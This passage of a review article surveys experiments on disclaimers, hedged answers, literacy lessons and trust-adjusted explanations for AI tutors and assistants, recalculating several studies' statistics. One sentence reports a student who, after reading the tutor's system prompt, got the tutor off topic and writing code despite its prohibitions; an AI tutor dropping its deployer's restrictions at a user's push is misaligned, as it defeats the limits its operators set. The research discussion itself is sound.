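The disclosures of the tutor's instructions made no significant difference to scores, and students who read them changed about as many options as those who read the unrelated text. But students who read the full system prompt gained less confidence in their answers, a statistically significant difference. The short summary had no clear effect on confidence.

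Bo and colleagues describe this as calibrating students' confidence, meaning bringing it closer to their chance of being right. Since scores fell, a smaller rise in confidence was more appropriate. But the smaller rise could still reflect a general loss of confidence that affected students with right and wrong answers equally. A better test of calibration would be whether confidence rose less among students who ended up wrong than among those who ended up right.

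Reading about the tutor's goals also raised expectations. Students who read either the system prompt or the summary raised their ratings of how helpful the tutor would be by 0.36 points, compared with 0.03 for the others. After using the tutor, the two groups lowered their ratings by 1.28 and 0.83 points, ending 0.92 and 0.80 points below where they had started. The disclosures seem to have left students more disappointed without much affecting their final opinion.

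Reading the system prompt also affected how students began their conversations. Bo and colleagues sorted first messages into copies of the assignment question, paraphrases, general questions about the topic, and everything else. Students who had read the system prompt were more likely to put the question in their own words and less likely to paste it in. The statistical test shows that the mix of message types differed between the three groups, but not that copying specifically did. An earlier study involving some of the same researchers (Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues, 2023) found that structured guidance on using a chatbot reduced copying.

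Copying less may help students understand a problem, because they have to restate it, but it might also make the tutor's answers worse. A pasted question contains all the options and no hint of what the student believes, while a student's own version may leave out an option or suggest an answer. Arvin's results show how much a suggestion can matter.

Some students took the list of restrictions as a challenge. One who had read the system prompt reported taking the tutor completely off topic and getting it to write code, though the instructions prohibited both. Off-topic first messages became slightly more common with both disclosures.

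### Who should check the answers

At the end, Bo and colleagues asked students what they thought of the tutor. About 42% of the responses were positive and 46% expressed disappointment, often over wrong or inconsistent answers. Most of the 33 students who compared it with ChatGPT preferred ChatGPT, although the tutor also ran on GPT-4.

No student mentioned the disclaimers. When asked what else they would have liked to know, students wanted statistics on the tutor's accuracy, a percentage showing its confidence in each answer, and a list of the course material it had learned from. Several suggested letting students rate its answers or report errors for others to see. Many also wanted help writing prompts, from general tips to complete sample conversations.

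Students also wanted easier ways to check the tutor's answers, such as citations to the textbook or specific course material. A citation is more useful than a disclaimer because it shows students where to look. It can be wrong, or point to a passage that doesn't support the answer, but students can find that out by checking the source.

Others did not want to check the tutor's answers at all. One student would not trust the tutor unless the professor guaranteed its answers. Another wanted a promise that, in exams and assignments, "any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". Bo and colleagues find this worrying. They conclude that casual users are reluctant to verify answers and likely to rely too much on tools provided by people in authority, such as teachers.

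The students have a point, though, because their university gave them the tutor for graded work, and a disclaimer left the checking to the people least able to do it. Instructors know the answers to their own questions and can test a tutor on them before the class uses it, including with messages like "is option c correct?".

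## Warning school pupils and adult learners that a tutor can be wrong

The tutor in the database course often misled students. At a secondary school in Tokyo in autumn 2025, Nagashima and colleagues studied a tutor that made no mistakes. They told some of the pupils, who were 12 or 13 years old, that the tutor could be wrong.

The tutor was an intelligent tutoring system for solving pairs of equations with two unknowns. Pupils first dragged each step into place from a list of options, and later typed the steps themselves. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback that the researchers had written in advance. The system used no language model, so it could not generate new hints or feedback.

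### A popup about a fox that made no mistakes

The tutor covered three ways of solving the equations, and a popup appeared three times as pupils moved on to new methods. For one group, it began "Maddox can make mistakes, so be careful to read his messages thoughtfully", followed by an instruction to think critically about his guidance. The other group saw "Please read Maddox's messages carefully!" The two versions of the tutor were otherwise identical.

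Comparing the warning with a second message is better than comparing it with no popup, because any popup might slow pupils down or draw their attention to the fox. But only the warning told pupils to think critically, and that instruction might have changed their behavior even without the mention of mistakes.

Pupils practiced for 15 minutes in each of two lessons. After absences, 252 of them remained in the sample:

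| Average per problem-solving step | Warned | Told to read carefully | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint requests | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Error rate | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Time spent (no unit given) | 1.60 | 1.36 | 0.39 |

Warned pupils asked for 45% more hints, although the hints were the same. Nagashima and colleagues compare this to a placebo effect, in which people behave differently because of what they expect from a system, regardless of what it does.

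The groups were unequal because the researchers needed more pupils on the version without the warning for another project. They randomly chose twelve pupils in each of the seven classes, 84 in total before absences, to see the warning, and everyone else saw the other message. The unequal split reduces precision only slightly, since groups of 84 and 168 give about as precise a comparison as two groups of 112.

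A bigger concern is that hint requests varied more among the warned pupils, who were also the smaller group. The researchers used ordinary regression, which gives p-values that are too low in that situation. Judging from the published averages, allowing for the difference in spread raises the p-value for hint requests to between 0.03 and 0.04. That is still below the usual threshold, but it isn't strong evidence when a study compares three outcomes.

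The averages also don't show whether the extra requests came from nearly every warned pupil asking a little more or from about eight who pressed the button constantly. In both groups the standard deviation was larger than the average, so some pupils must have asked for far more hints than most.

Nagashima and colleagues planned to measure learning with matching tests before and after the practice. Many pupils missed the second test because of unexpected class cancellations, and the paper reports results from neither test, so it is unknown whether the warned pupils learned more or less than the others. The first test's results would still have been useful. Pupils who know less probably ask for more hints, so adjusting for prior knowledge would have made the comparison more precise.

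The experiment also can't show whether a warning helps pupils catch errors, because it included none. *Fallible AI tutoring*, a current project from the same laboratory at Saarland University, may help answer this. It varies both how accurate a language-model tutor is and how confident it sounds.

### Why warned pupils asked for more hints

Nagashima and colleagues suggest that pupils may have doubted Maddox's feedback and asked for more hints to clarify it. If so, this was a weak way to check, because the hints also came from Maddox. A pupil who has found that x is 6 and y is 4 can check much better by putting both numbers back into the equations to see whether they work, without asking anyone. Such checks take time, and warned pupils did spend about 18% longer on each step, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

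The researchers also suggest that the warning made pupils more aware of their own uncertainty. If they could no longer treat the fox as an authority, they had to judge for themselves whether a step was right, and those who felt unsure may have wanted more support. That could be good, since *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) treats a request for help as a sign that learners know they are stuck, and with error rates near one half, many of the Tokyo pupils had reason to feel unsure. But requests for help would also rise if the warning had merely unsettled pupils who knew what to do.

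Another possibility is that pupils overused the hints. In many tutoring systems, hints begin with a general prompt and end by giving the answer, so a pupil can click through to it without thinking. Researchers call this "gaming the system". In *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming*, Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel found that students tended to do worse in exams if a larger share of their questions to a chatbot asked for solutions. This doesn't show that the questions caused the bad results, since struggling students have more reason to ask for solutions.

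*From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), a study of AI tutors for students preparing for competitive exams, argues that looking at the answer first can be a sensible way to decide how much effort to put into a homework problem.

Before chatbots, researchers worried at least as much about pupils who asked for too little help. Education Week (2011) reported on an analysis of how high school students used the help button in mathematics software. After an error, about 25% asked for help and 75% tried again, and the share asking never rose above 30% however many errors they made. One of the researchers, Ido Roll, then helped test software that commented on students' use of help. According to Education Week, it counted both failing to ask when stuck and asking only to get the answer as "help mistakes". By that standard, some of the extra requests in Tokyo may have been for help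 that was needed, and others may have been mistaken attempts just to get the answer.

Pupils who understood the extra hints should have made fewer errors, and so should pupils who clicked through to the answer before attempting a step, provided that Maddox's last hint gave the answer. Warned pupils made about as many errors as the others, so the error rates don't give much support to either explanation, though a small improvement could have gone undetected. The order and timing of the clicks would be more informative. A pupil who tries a step, asks for a hint and spends half a minute on it is probably using help differently from one who asks for three hints in four seconds.

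Asking a language-model tutor for more hints has a further drawback, because each hint could be wrong. If 5% of a tutor's hints were wrong and pupils asked for them at the rates in the Tokyo experiment, then over 100 steps unwarned pupils would see about four wrong hints and warned pupils between five and six. The warning would have to make pupils better at spotting errors just to offset the extra ones they saw.

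### Doubt in every reply, and shorter replies

A pupil may have forgotten a popup warning by the time a doubtful hint appears. Li and colleagues instead expressed doubt in the replies themselves. Their study is part of a line of work on older learners. In the doctoral thesis *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, Li (2025) investigated how adults use flawed AI-generated teaching material and how it affects them, and gave guidelines for assessing the likely harm before deploying such a system.

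In the 2026 study, learners in a STEM lesson used chatbots that sometimes made errors. One version expressed uncertainty in every reply, and another gave less wordy replies. The design was quasi-experimental, as in the team's earlier statistics lesson, where learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Li and colleagues estimated the effects with Bayesian causal inference, which combines the data with assumptions about what causes what and gives a range of probable effects. The conclusions therefore depend partly on those assumptions.

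Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always expressed doubt, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make its expressions of doubt more credible and keep learners who stop using the chatbot engaged in the lesson.

A chatbot's expressions of doubt help learners find errors when they are more common in wrong replies than in right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 replies and 20 are wrong. If it sounds unsure in all 100, a learner who already knows its error rate gains nothing, because a reply that sounds unsure still has a 20% chance of being wrong. Now suppose it sounds unsure in 15 of the 20 wrong replies and only 10 of the 80 right ones. The learner then knows which replies to check, because those that sound unsure are wrong 60% of the time (15 of 25) and those that sound sure are wrong about 7% of the time (5 of 75).

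Constant doubt is therefore more like a disclaimer than an ordinary hedged answer. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but this would also fit with them using the chatbot less, and the researchers' mention of learners abandoning it suggests the same explanation. In an experiment on medical questions by Kim and colleagues, doubtful wording raised people's accuracy, but that doesn't show that they learned how to answer later questions.

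The effect on learning probably depends on what learners do after they reject a reply. Someone who rejects a wrong explanation and then works through the textbook may learn more than if the chatbot had been right, but someone who simply moves on avoids a mistake without learning anything. Learners who reject a correct explanation may miss help they needed.

The shorter replies contained no warning, yet they made learners better at detecting errors that involved logical fallacies. This may be because an argument is easier to follow in a shorter reply.

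Brevity did not lead learners to consult other sources more. They presumably caught these errors by reading the reply more closely, which works for only some kinds of mistake. If a chatbot gives a sample's large size as proof that it is representative, a careful reader can see that the conclusion doesn't follow. If it gives the wrong formula for a standard error, a beginner could reread the reply and find nothing odd, because catching that error takes prior knowledge or a textbook.

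### A four-minute lesson on ChatGPT's limits

Teaching learners what kinds of mistakes to expect might help more than telling them that mistakes happen. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson of this kind on Estonian students in their last year of high school. They invited 72 schools in October 2024, and ten took part. The final sample was 36 students, aged 18 or 19.

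The lesson was a text that students read online for an average of 4.3 minutes. It explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, showed how to write clear prompts, and described the model's weaknesses. Screenshots showed real mistakes, including one in which ChatGPT described the Estonian statesman Jaan Tõnisson as a wrestler. The text also explained that such mistakes are hard to notice because ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong, and may explain quantum physics well but then fail at a simple logic problem. The text ended with advice to ask a question several times, ask for the reasoning and check facts elsewhere.

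The comparison group read only the opening of the text, which described what ChatGPT is and why it is useful. All the students then attempted eight puzzles from the Kangaroo mathematics competition, written for seventh- and eighth-graders. Each puzzle had a screenshot below it showing GPT-4o's answer and reasoning. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Students either accepted GPT-4o's answer or chose from four others.

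Puppart and Aru did not test anyone before the lesson, so its effect can only be estimated by comparing the two groups:

| | Read the lesson (19 students) | Read only the opening (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 37 of 76 (48.7%) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) |
| Right suggestions refused | 28 of 76 (36.8%) | 13 of 68 (19.1%) |

The difference in over-reliance was not statistically significant, but the difference in under-reliance was (p = 0.025). Students who had read the lesson rejected correct suggestions almost twice as often.

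They may not have learned much about ChatGPT's weaknesses. Afterwards, they rated their gains in understanding how ChatGPT works and how to use it significantly higher than the comparison group did, but not their gains in understanding its limits and risks. Puppart and Aru suggest they may already have known about these.

Some of the mistakes were visible in the screenshots. In a puzzle about weighing five objects, GPT-4o's reasoning gave one of them a weight of −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its answer. In another puzzle, about four girls aged 3, 8, 12 and 14, GPT-4o at one point gave one girl's age as 6, and 21 students accepted its answer. Students needed no outside knowledge to find either error, so those who accepted the answers either did not read the reasoning closely or did not let it affect their decision.

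Across both groups, students who refused a wrong suggestion then solved the puzzle in only 22 of 69 cases (32%), hardly better than picking one of the four remaining options at random. So even a lesson that greatly reduced over-reliance would not have raised their scores by much. Refusing a right suggestion guaranteed a wrong answer, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options.

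As a result, the students got 43% of the puzzles right, when they could have scored 50% by accepting every suggestion. If both groups were equally good at solving the puzzles after refusing wrong suggestions, those who read the lesson scored about 40% and the others about 47%. The lesson would then have lowered accuracy because it made students refuse more good advice than bad, as the warning did in the made-up statistics class.

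The lesson might have worked better in a more natural setting. Most of its practical advice was about how to question ChatGPT, but the students had only a screenshot, so they could not ask ChatGPT to try again or explain a step.

### What a study of 36 students can show

The title of the paper is stronger than the evidence. The over-reliance rate was 7 percentage points lower among students who had read the lesson, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The lesson may have helped a good deal, done nothing or made things somewhat worse. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.236 for this comparison, which counts only differences in one direction. The usual two-sided test, which Puppart and Aru used for under-reliance, gives about 0.47.)

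An experiment with 18 students per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.93 standard deviations or larger, according to the formula used for the database course. For over-reliance, that is a fall of about 27 points. Detecting a true effect as small as the one observed would take about 250 students per group, and Puppart and Aru call for larger experiments.

The rise in under-reliance is better supported, but its size is very uncertain. The observed rise was 18 points, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 33. In a study this small, only a difference of at least 15 points is significant, so if the true rise were 8 points, it would have reached significance only if the study overestimated it.

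Puppart and Aru's exclusions may also have affected the result. Of the 42 students who finished, they dropped five for reading the lesson in less than 30 seconds and one for completing the questionnaire in under six minutes. The 30-second rule did not apply to the short text, so it removed careless readers only from the group with the lesson. The students who remained in that group may have been more careful than those in the other group, and perhaps more likely to reject any advice.

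Puppart and Aru find the rise in under-reliance hard to explain. They reject the idea that seeing ChatGPT's flaws made students averse to all its suggestions, because over-reliance should then have fallen as well. But over-reliance did fall slightly, and the confidence interval easily includes a fall of 18 points, which would match the rise in under-reliance. Students may have become warier of everything ChatGPT suggested, but the data are too limited to tell.

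The time students took is more consistent with general wariness than with better judgment. Those who took longer over wrong suggestions were less likely to accept them, which Puppart and Aru interpret as evidence that over-reliance comes from thinking too fast. But those who took longer over right suggestions were also less likely to accept them, and the correlation was almost as strong (0.35 compared with −0.41). Slower students seem to have rejected more advice, whether right or wrong. Students who tried to solve the puzzles themselves may also have taken longer and often got them wrong.

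Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel with better results, in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They point out that most earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. But their own study had a sample of 36, so chance could explain the disagreement just as well.

### When learners met the warning, and what researchers counted

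Pupils in Tokyo saw the popup before any of the hints it warned about, so they had to remember it while working on equations. The uncertain chatbot expressed doubt when a learner had to decide whether to believe a reply, but it did so every time, and people tend to stop noticing messages that never change. Of the three warnings, only the Estonian text explained what errors look like. Students started the puzzles right after reading it, whereas a class would normally have to remember such a lesson for weeks.

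The three studies also measured different things. Maddox was always right, so pupils could not over-rely on him, and any who trusted his guidance less because of the warning were under-relying. Nagashima and colleagues might well have found such under-reliance if they had recorded whether pupils followed the hints. Instead they counted hint requests, which can rise either because pupils are thinking harder or because they have given up.

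In Puppart and Aru's experiment in Estonia, the lesson did harm on the puzzles where ChatGPT was right. If they had used only wrong suggestions, they would have reported a small and inconclusive improvement. They did not measure learning, however, and a student who rejects a correct answer to work on a puzzle may benefit from the attempt. Li and colleagues did measure learning, and found no consistent benefit when learners adopted fewer wrong answers.

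## Disclaimers and hedged answers tested on right and wrong advice

In an Estonian experiment, students who had read about ChatGPT's mistakes seemed to reject more of its suggestions, whether right or wrong. The experiment was too small to show whether disclosure can help people tell good advice from bad or only makes them follow less of it. Other researchers have deliberately given people, mostly adults recruited online, both right and wrong advice and counted their responses to each.

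*Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates the two possibilities with signal detection theory, a method for analyzing yes-or-no judgments. Discrimination is how well a person tells right advice from wrong. Response bias is a general tendency to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality. The standard formulas are:

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice followed) + z(share of wrong advice followed)]

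Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. The value of c is negative for people who lean towards accepting advice and positive for those who lean towards rejecting it. In the made-up statistics class, the warning lowered d′ only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.25, but raised c from −0.68 to 0.13.

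Measuring only accuracy can miss this kind of shift. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people were about equally accurate with different designs of a decision-support system, but designs that made recommendations led them to decide based on less evidence.

### Four versions of the same advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson's trial, first posted in December 2024, used GPT-4o as the assistant. Each of the 400 participants, all in the United States, answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars (the true counts were 403 and 856). They answered each question and rated their confidence both before and after reading the advice. At both stages, they earned a small bonus for right LSAT answers and for estimates within 10% of the true count.

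The researchers prepared right and wrong advice beforehand, and each person saw it in one of four versions:

- Plain advice gave an answer and an explanation.
- The disclaimer version added the same sentence to every piece of advice, starting "Remember to verify this information".
- The highlighted version marked the words GPT-4o had been least sure of as it produced them. Red meant a probability below about 37%, and pink meant 37% to 61%.
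- The implicit version argued for an answer without stating it. For the jars, it left out the last step of the calculation, so people had to do it themselves.

The table gives the published ratios for disagreements, with d′ and c calculated from them. The paper calls RAIR "relative LLM reliance". For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it.

| Task and version | Over-reliance | RAIR | RSR | d′ | c |
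|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: plain | 56% | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Logic: disclaimer | 44% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Logic: highlighted | 38% | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Logic: implicit | 37% | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Jars: plain | 61% | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars: disclaimer | 53% | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.57 | −0.36 |
| Jars: highlighted | 58% | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.64 | −0.52 |
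| Jars: implicit | 45% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

On the logic questions, all three changes reduced over-reliance. Highlighting and the implicit answer also reduced how much of the right advice people followed, though not significantly, while with the disclaimer people followed slightly more of it. Only the disclaimer significantly raised the ratio of RAIR to over-reliance, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). Bo, Wan and Anderson conclude that the disclaimer, a fixed sentence, improved appropriate reliance more than the specialized methods did.

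The result is less secure than that conclusion suggests. The p-values seem to count differences in one direction only, because two equal RAIRs for the jars (0.80 and 0.80) come with p = 0.5, where a two-sided test would give a value near 1. Counting both directions would roughly double the 0.04. The researchers also compared this ratio with the plain version twelve times, once per intervention for the logic questions and three times per intervention, at different cut-offs, for the jars. They found only one significant improvement. The rise in RAIR from 0.66 to 0.71 amounts to only two or three answers, because the published accuracies imply that each group had about 52 cases in which only the advice was right.

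In the jar task, the disclaimer did not change d′. People followed less wrong advice and less right advice, as in the made-up class, though neither change was significant. The implicit version did worst, because people followed 45% of the advice whether or not it would have improved their estimate. Many people may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort. (The paper gives p = 0.17 for the fall in RAIR from 0.80 to 0.45. This is probably a misprint, because a smaller fall at another cut-off has p < 0.001.)

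The tasks may differ because a reader can check a logical argument against the question but can't count beans hidden behind other beans. If the disclaimer prompted people to check, it could help only where checking was possible. But the timings give this idea little support, since people who saw the disclaimer spent only slightly longer on the advice than those who saw the plain version. They also couldn't ask GPT-4o questions, and the researchers had asked them not to use other sources, so they could verify the advice only by thinking again.

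None of the three changes to the advice significantly affected people's final accuracy in either task. Across all four versions, people's confidence in their logic answers rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made a good decision, but highlighting was the only single version where this difference was significant. Among people who followed the advice on the logic questions, the disclaimer was the only version where confidence rose significantly less when the advice was wrong than when it was right. On the jars, only the implicit version produced significantly larger rises in confidence after good decisions than after bad ones. People rated the advice as less helpful with all three changes, and they also rated it as less accurate with highlighting.

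A later review of 18 studies, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. In a randomized trial it cites, by Kıyak and colleagues, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed diagnostic advice. Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail, which improved error detection in work by Cabrera and colleagues (2023).

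Users' knowledge of the subject may matter more than a one-sentence warning. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a RAIR of 0.64 and an RSR of 0.65 for physicians using an assistant called CORA. These rates give a d′ of about 0.74, higher than for any version in the 2024 trial, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

### Doubt at the start of an answer

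Kim and colleagues tested a warning that appeared on only some answers. In September 2023, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants could also use any other source.

One group saw only plain answers. In two others, half of the system's answers opened with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group had no AI system. Kim and colleagues did not expect people to know the answers unaided, so they did not collect initial answers. The table therefore shows agreement with the system instead of switching. For the group without AI, agreement means giving the same answer as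 the system without having seen it.

| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answers correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 |

First-person doubt significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with plain answers. Impersonal doubt also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by smaller, non-significant amounts. The two wordings did not differ significantly on either measure, so the difference between them could be due to chance. People were significantly less willing to use the system when it expressed first-person doubt than when it gave plain answers or expressed impersonal doubt.

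In both groups, people agreed less with the AI system but were no less sure of their own final answers overall. Even the first-person group did no better than people without an AI system, which is less surprising given that half of the system's answers were wrong.

Kim and colleagues then looked separately at the system's right and wrong answers. They had not planned this analysis in advance. With only two possible answers, the figures can be converted into the share of right and wrong answers people agreed with:

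| Group and answers seen | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, no doubt | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, doubt | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, no doubt | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, doubt | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

Within the first-person group, doubt lowered agreement with wrong answers by 8 points and with right answers by 3. Users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, barely changed. The drops differed because agreement with right answers was already close to 100%, where the same increase in caution lowers agreement less than it does near 50%.

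The larger difference is between the groups. Even when wrong answers expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group agreed with 56.4% of them, compared with 67.0% in the plain group. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some questions may have made people more careful on all of them, so part of the effect resembles that of a general warning. These estimates are rough because each person saw only about two answers of each kind.

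The researchers placed the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. If it helped people choose better, they must have checked the answers themselves, and there is some evidence that they did. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the answers worded with doubt and 23.0% of the others. Participants in the LSAT trial could not search the internet.

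When Kim and colleagues asked participants when and why the system expressed doubt, 102 of 186 said it had been unable to answer that particular question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected that it was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human.

### What happens when doubt does not follow the errors

A hedge that appears on only some answers can change the odds that an answer is wrong:

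odds that a hedged answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × (share of wrong answers hedged ÷ share of right answers hedged)

The fraction in brackets is 1 for a disclaimer, for the statistics chatbot that always sounded unsure, and for the random hedges in Kim's experiment, so none of them changes the odds. If an assistant hedges more often when it is right, the fraction is below 1 and its hedges steer users away from correct answers.

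In tests, recent models hedge wrong answers more often than right ones, but the ratio of the two rates is not far above 1. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models with downloadable weights, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a ratio of 2.2. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones.

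A user who rejected every hedged answer and accepted the rest would therefore have avoided only a quarter of the errors, while rejecting a ninth of the right answers. The instructions asked the models to be accurate and concise, which may have discouraged hedging and made it a weaker sign of error. But *MRI-Eval* (2026) found that hedging predicted errors no better than chance in 5,460 free-text answers from four models to questions about MRI scanners.

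In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) measured how well-placed and badly placed hedges affect people's decisions. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks it out and places it. The person can't see the board, so they must judge from GPT-4.1's message whether it took the right piece. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 British adults and asked what they would do next. GPT-4.1 had chosen correctly about 36% of the time.

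| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

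With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong. A precise description helped a good deal, even though it expressed no doubt, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. The researchers, who knew the right pieces, then added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. With these hedges, people could tell right moves from wrong about as well as those who could see the board.

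No real assistant has that knowledge. In the more realistic version, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the intended one and added a hedge when it spread the probability over many pieces. Of the 42 moves this rule flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have fallen on wrong moves nearly as often.

People still took these hedges seriously. When a hedge appeared on a right move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. On wrong moves that the rule missed, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, possibly because people took the lack of a hedge as reassurance. Overall, they were clearly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw perfectly placed hedges. They also did worse than people who saw the description alone, but that difference was not significant.

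Poelitz and colleagues summarize the earlier medical experiment as showing no gain in accuracy, but Kim and colleagues did report one. The medical and puzzle results are compatible because the medical participants could investigate a doubtful answer, while the puzzle participants had only the message to rely on and chose their next step without seeing the outcome. A poorly placed hedge can still help a user who has a good way to check the answer. Without one, the quality of the user's decision depends heavily on which answers are hedged.

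Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which matching a model's wording to its internal confidence helped people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Changing the advice when trust is very high or very low

Another approach is to vary the message by user. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, reasoned that people who trust an assistant too much need reasons to doubt it, while people who trust it too little need reasons to take it seriously.

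Their participants worked through 30 problems each. For each one, a person answered alone, saw the AI system's answer and its stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10. This rating determined what came with the next piece of advice:

- Below 5, the system added a short explanation supporting its answer.
- Above 8, it added a counter-explanation, with one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong.
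- From 5 to 8, it added nothing.

Most of the experiments used a simulated system whose accuracy the researchers controlled. About 30 members of the public per condition answered two-option science questions, and about 20 doctors per condition made diagnoses. Without any adjustment, doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

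When users' trust was low, supporting explanations cut under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the system. When trust was high, counter-explanations cut over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Over-reliance and under-reliance combined fell by 19% to 36% when trust was high, so users were not just rejecting more advice regardless of whether it was right. The two kinds of explanation did not seem to interfere with each other when used together.

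Srinivasan and Thomason also tested the idea with a real language model, Meta's small LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions:

| Moments measured | Measure | No adjustment | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust below 5 | Under-reliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Trust above 8 | Over-reliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Either | Over-reliance plus under-reliance | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Either | Correct final answers after disagreement | 58.4% | 67.8% |

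Under-reliance is 1 minus RAIR, so the third row also shows how much better people told right advice from wrong. The gap between the shares of right and wrong advice they followed widened from 16.5 to 31.8 points, which a general increase in caution could not have caused by itself.

Unlike a disclaimer, the explanations gave people something to evaluate. In the test with LLaMA, a counter-explanation also indicated that the model had not always reached the same answer to that question. The model worked through each question ten times and offered its most frequent answer. The counter-explanation came from an attempt that had reached the other answer, so there was none to show if all ten agreed.

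Always showing explanations worked less well. On the science questions with an overconfident system, people with high trust did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they saw none. Always showing supporting explanations lowered doctors' accuracy. This fits the concern that people stop paying attention to a message that never changes, although constant explanations also exposed them to more arguments for wrong answers.

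Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, since those who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering. In a separate test, a 10-second pause after the advice, with no explanation, reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

An explanation on one question can change the trust a person reports before the next, which weakens the comparisons at high and low trust. The moments of low trust in the adjusted group may have involved different people or easier questions than those in the other group. High trust is also sometimes justified. The simulated system with accurate confidence ratings was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for people answering the science questions on their own.

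The method would also be hard to use in ordinary assistants. Participants learned the right answer after every question, so they could keep revising their trust, and they reported it 30 times. Srinivasan and Thomason tried instead to estimate trust from the interactions, using signs such as how often the system had recently been right. Their best estimate correlated with reported trust at only about 0.5, and none of their estimates reliably identified when trust was very high or very low.

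## Stated error rates and general warnings outside education

Unlike Srinivasan and Thomason's participants, users of ordinary assistants seldom learn the right answer after each question. At most, they see the system's accuracy rate or a warning that it makes mistakes.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested both kinds of message in three experiments. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease. They looked at pictures of tissue samples and classified each as positive or negative, depending on whether dark or light cells were more common. After some practice, they classified 60 samples with an AI system's recommendation shown above each one, then 25 more without the AI.

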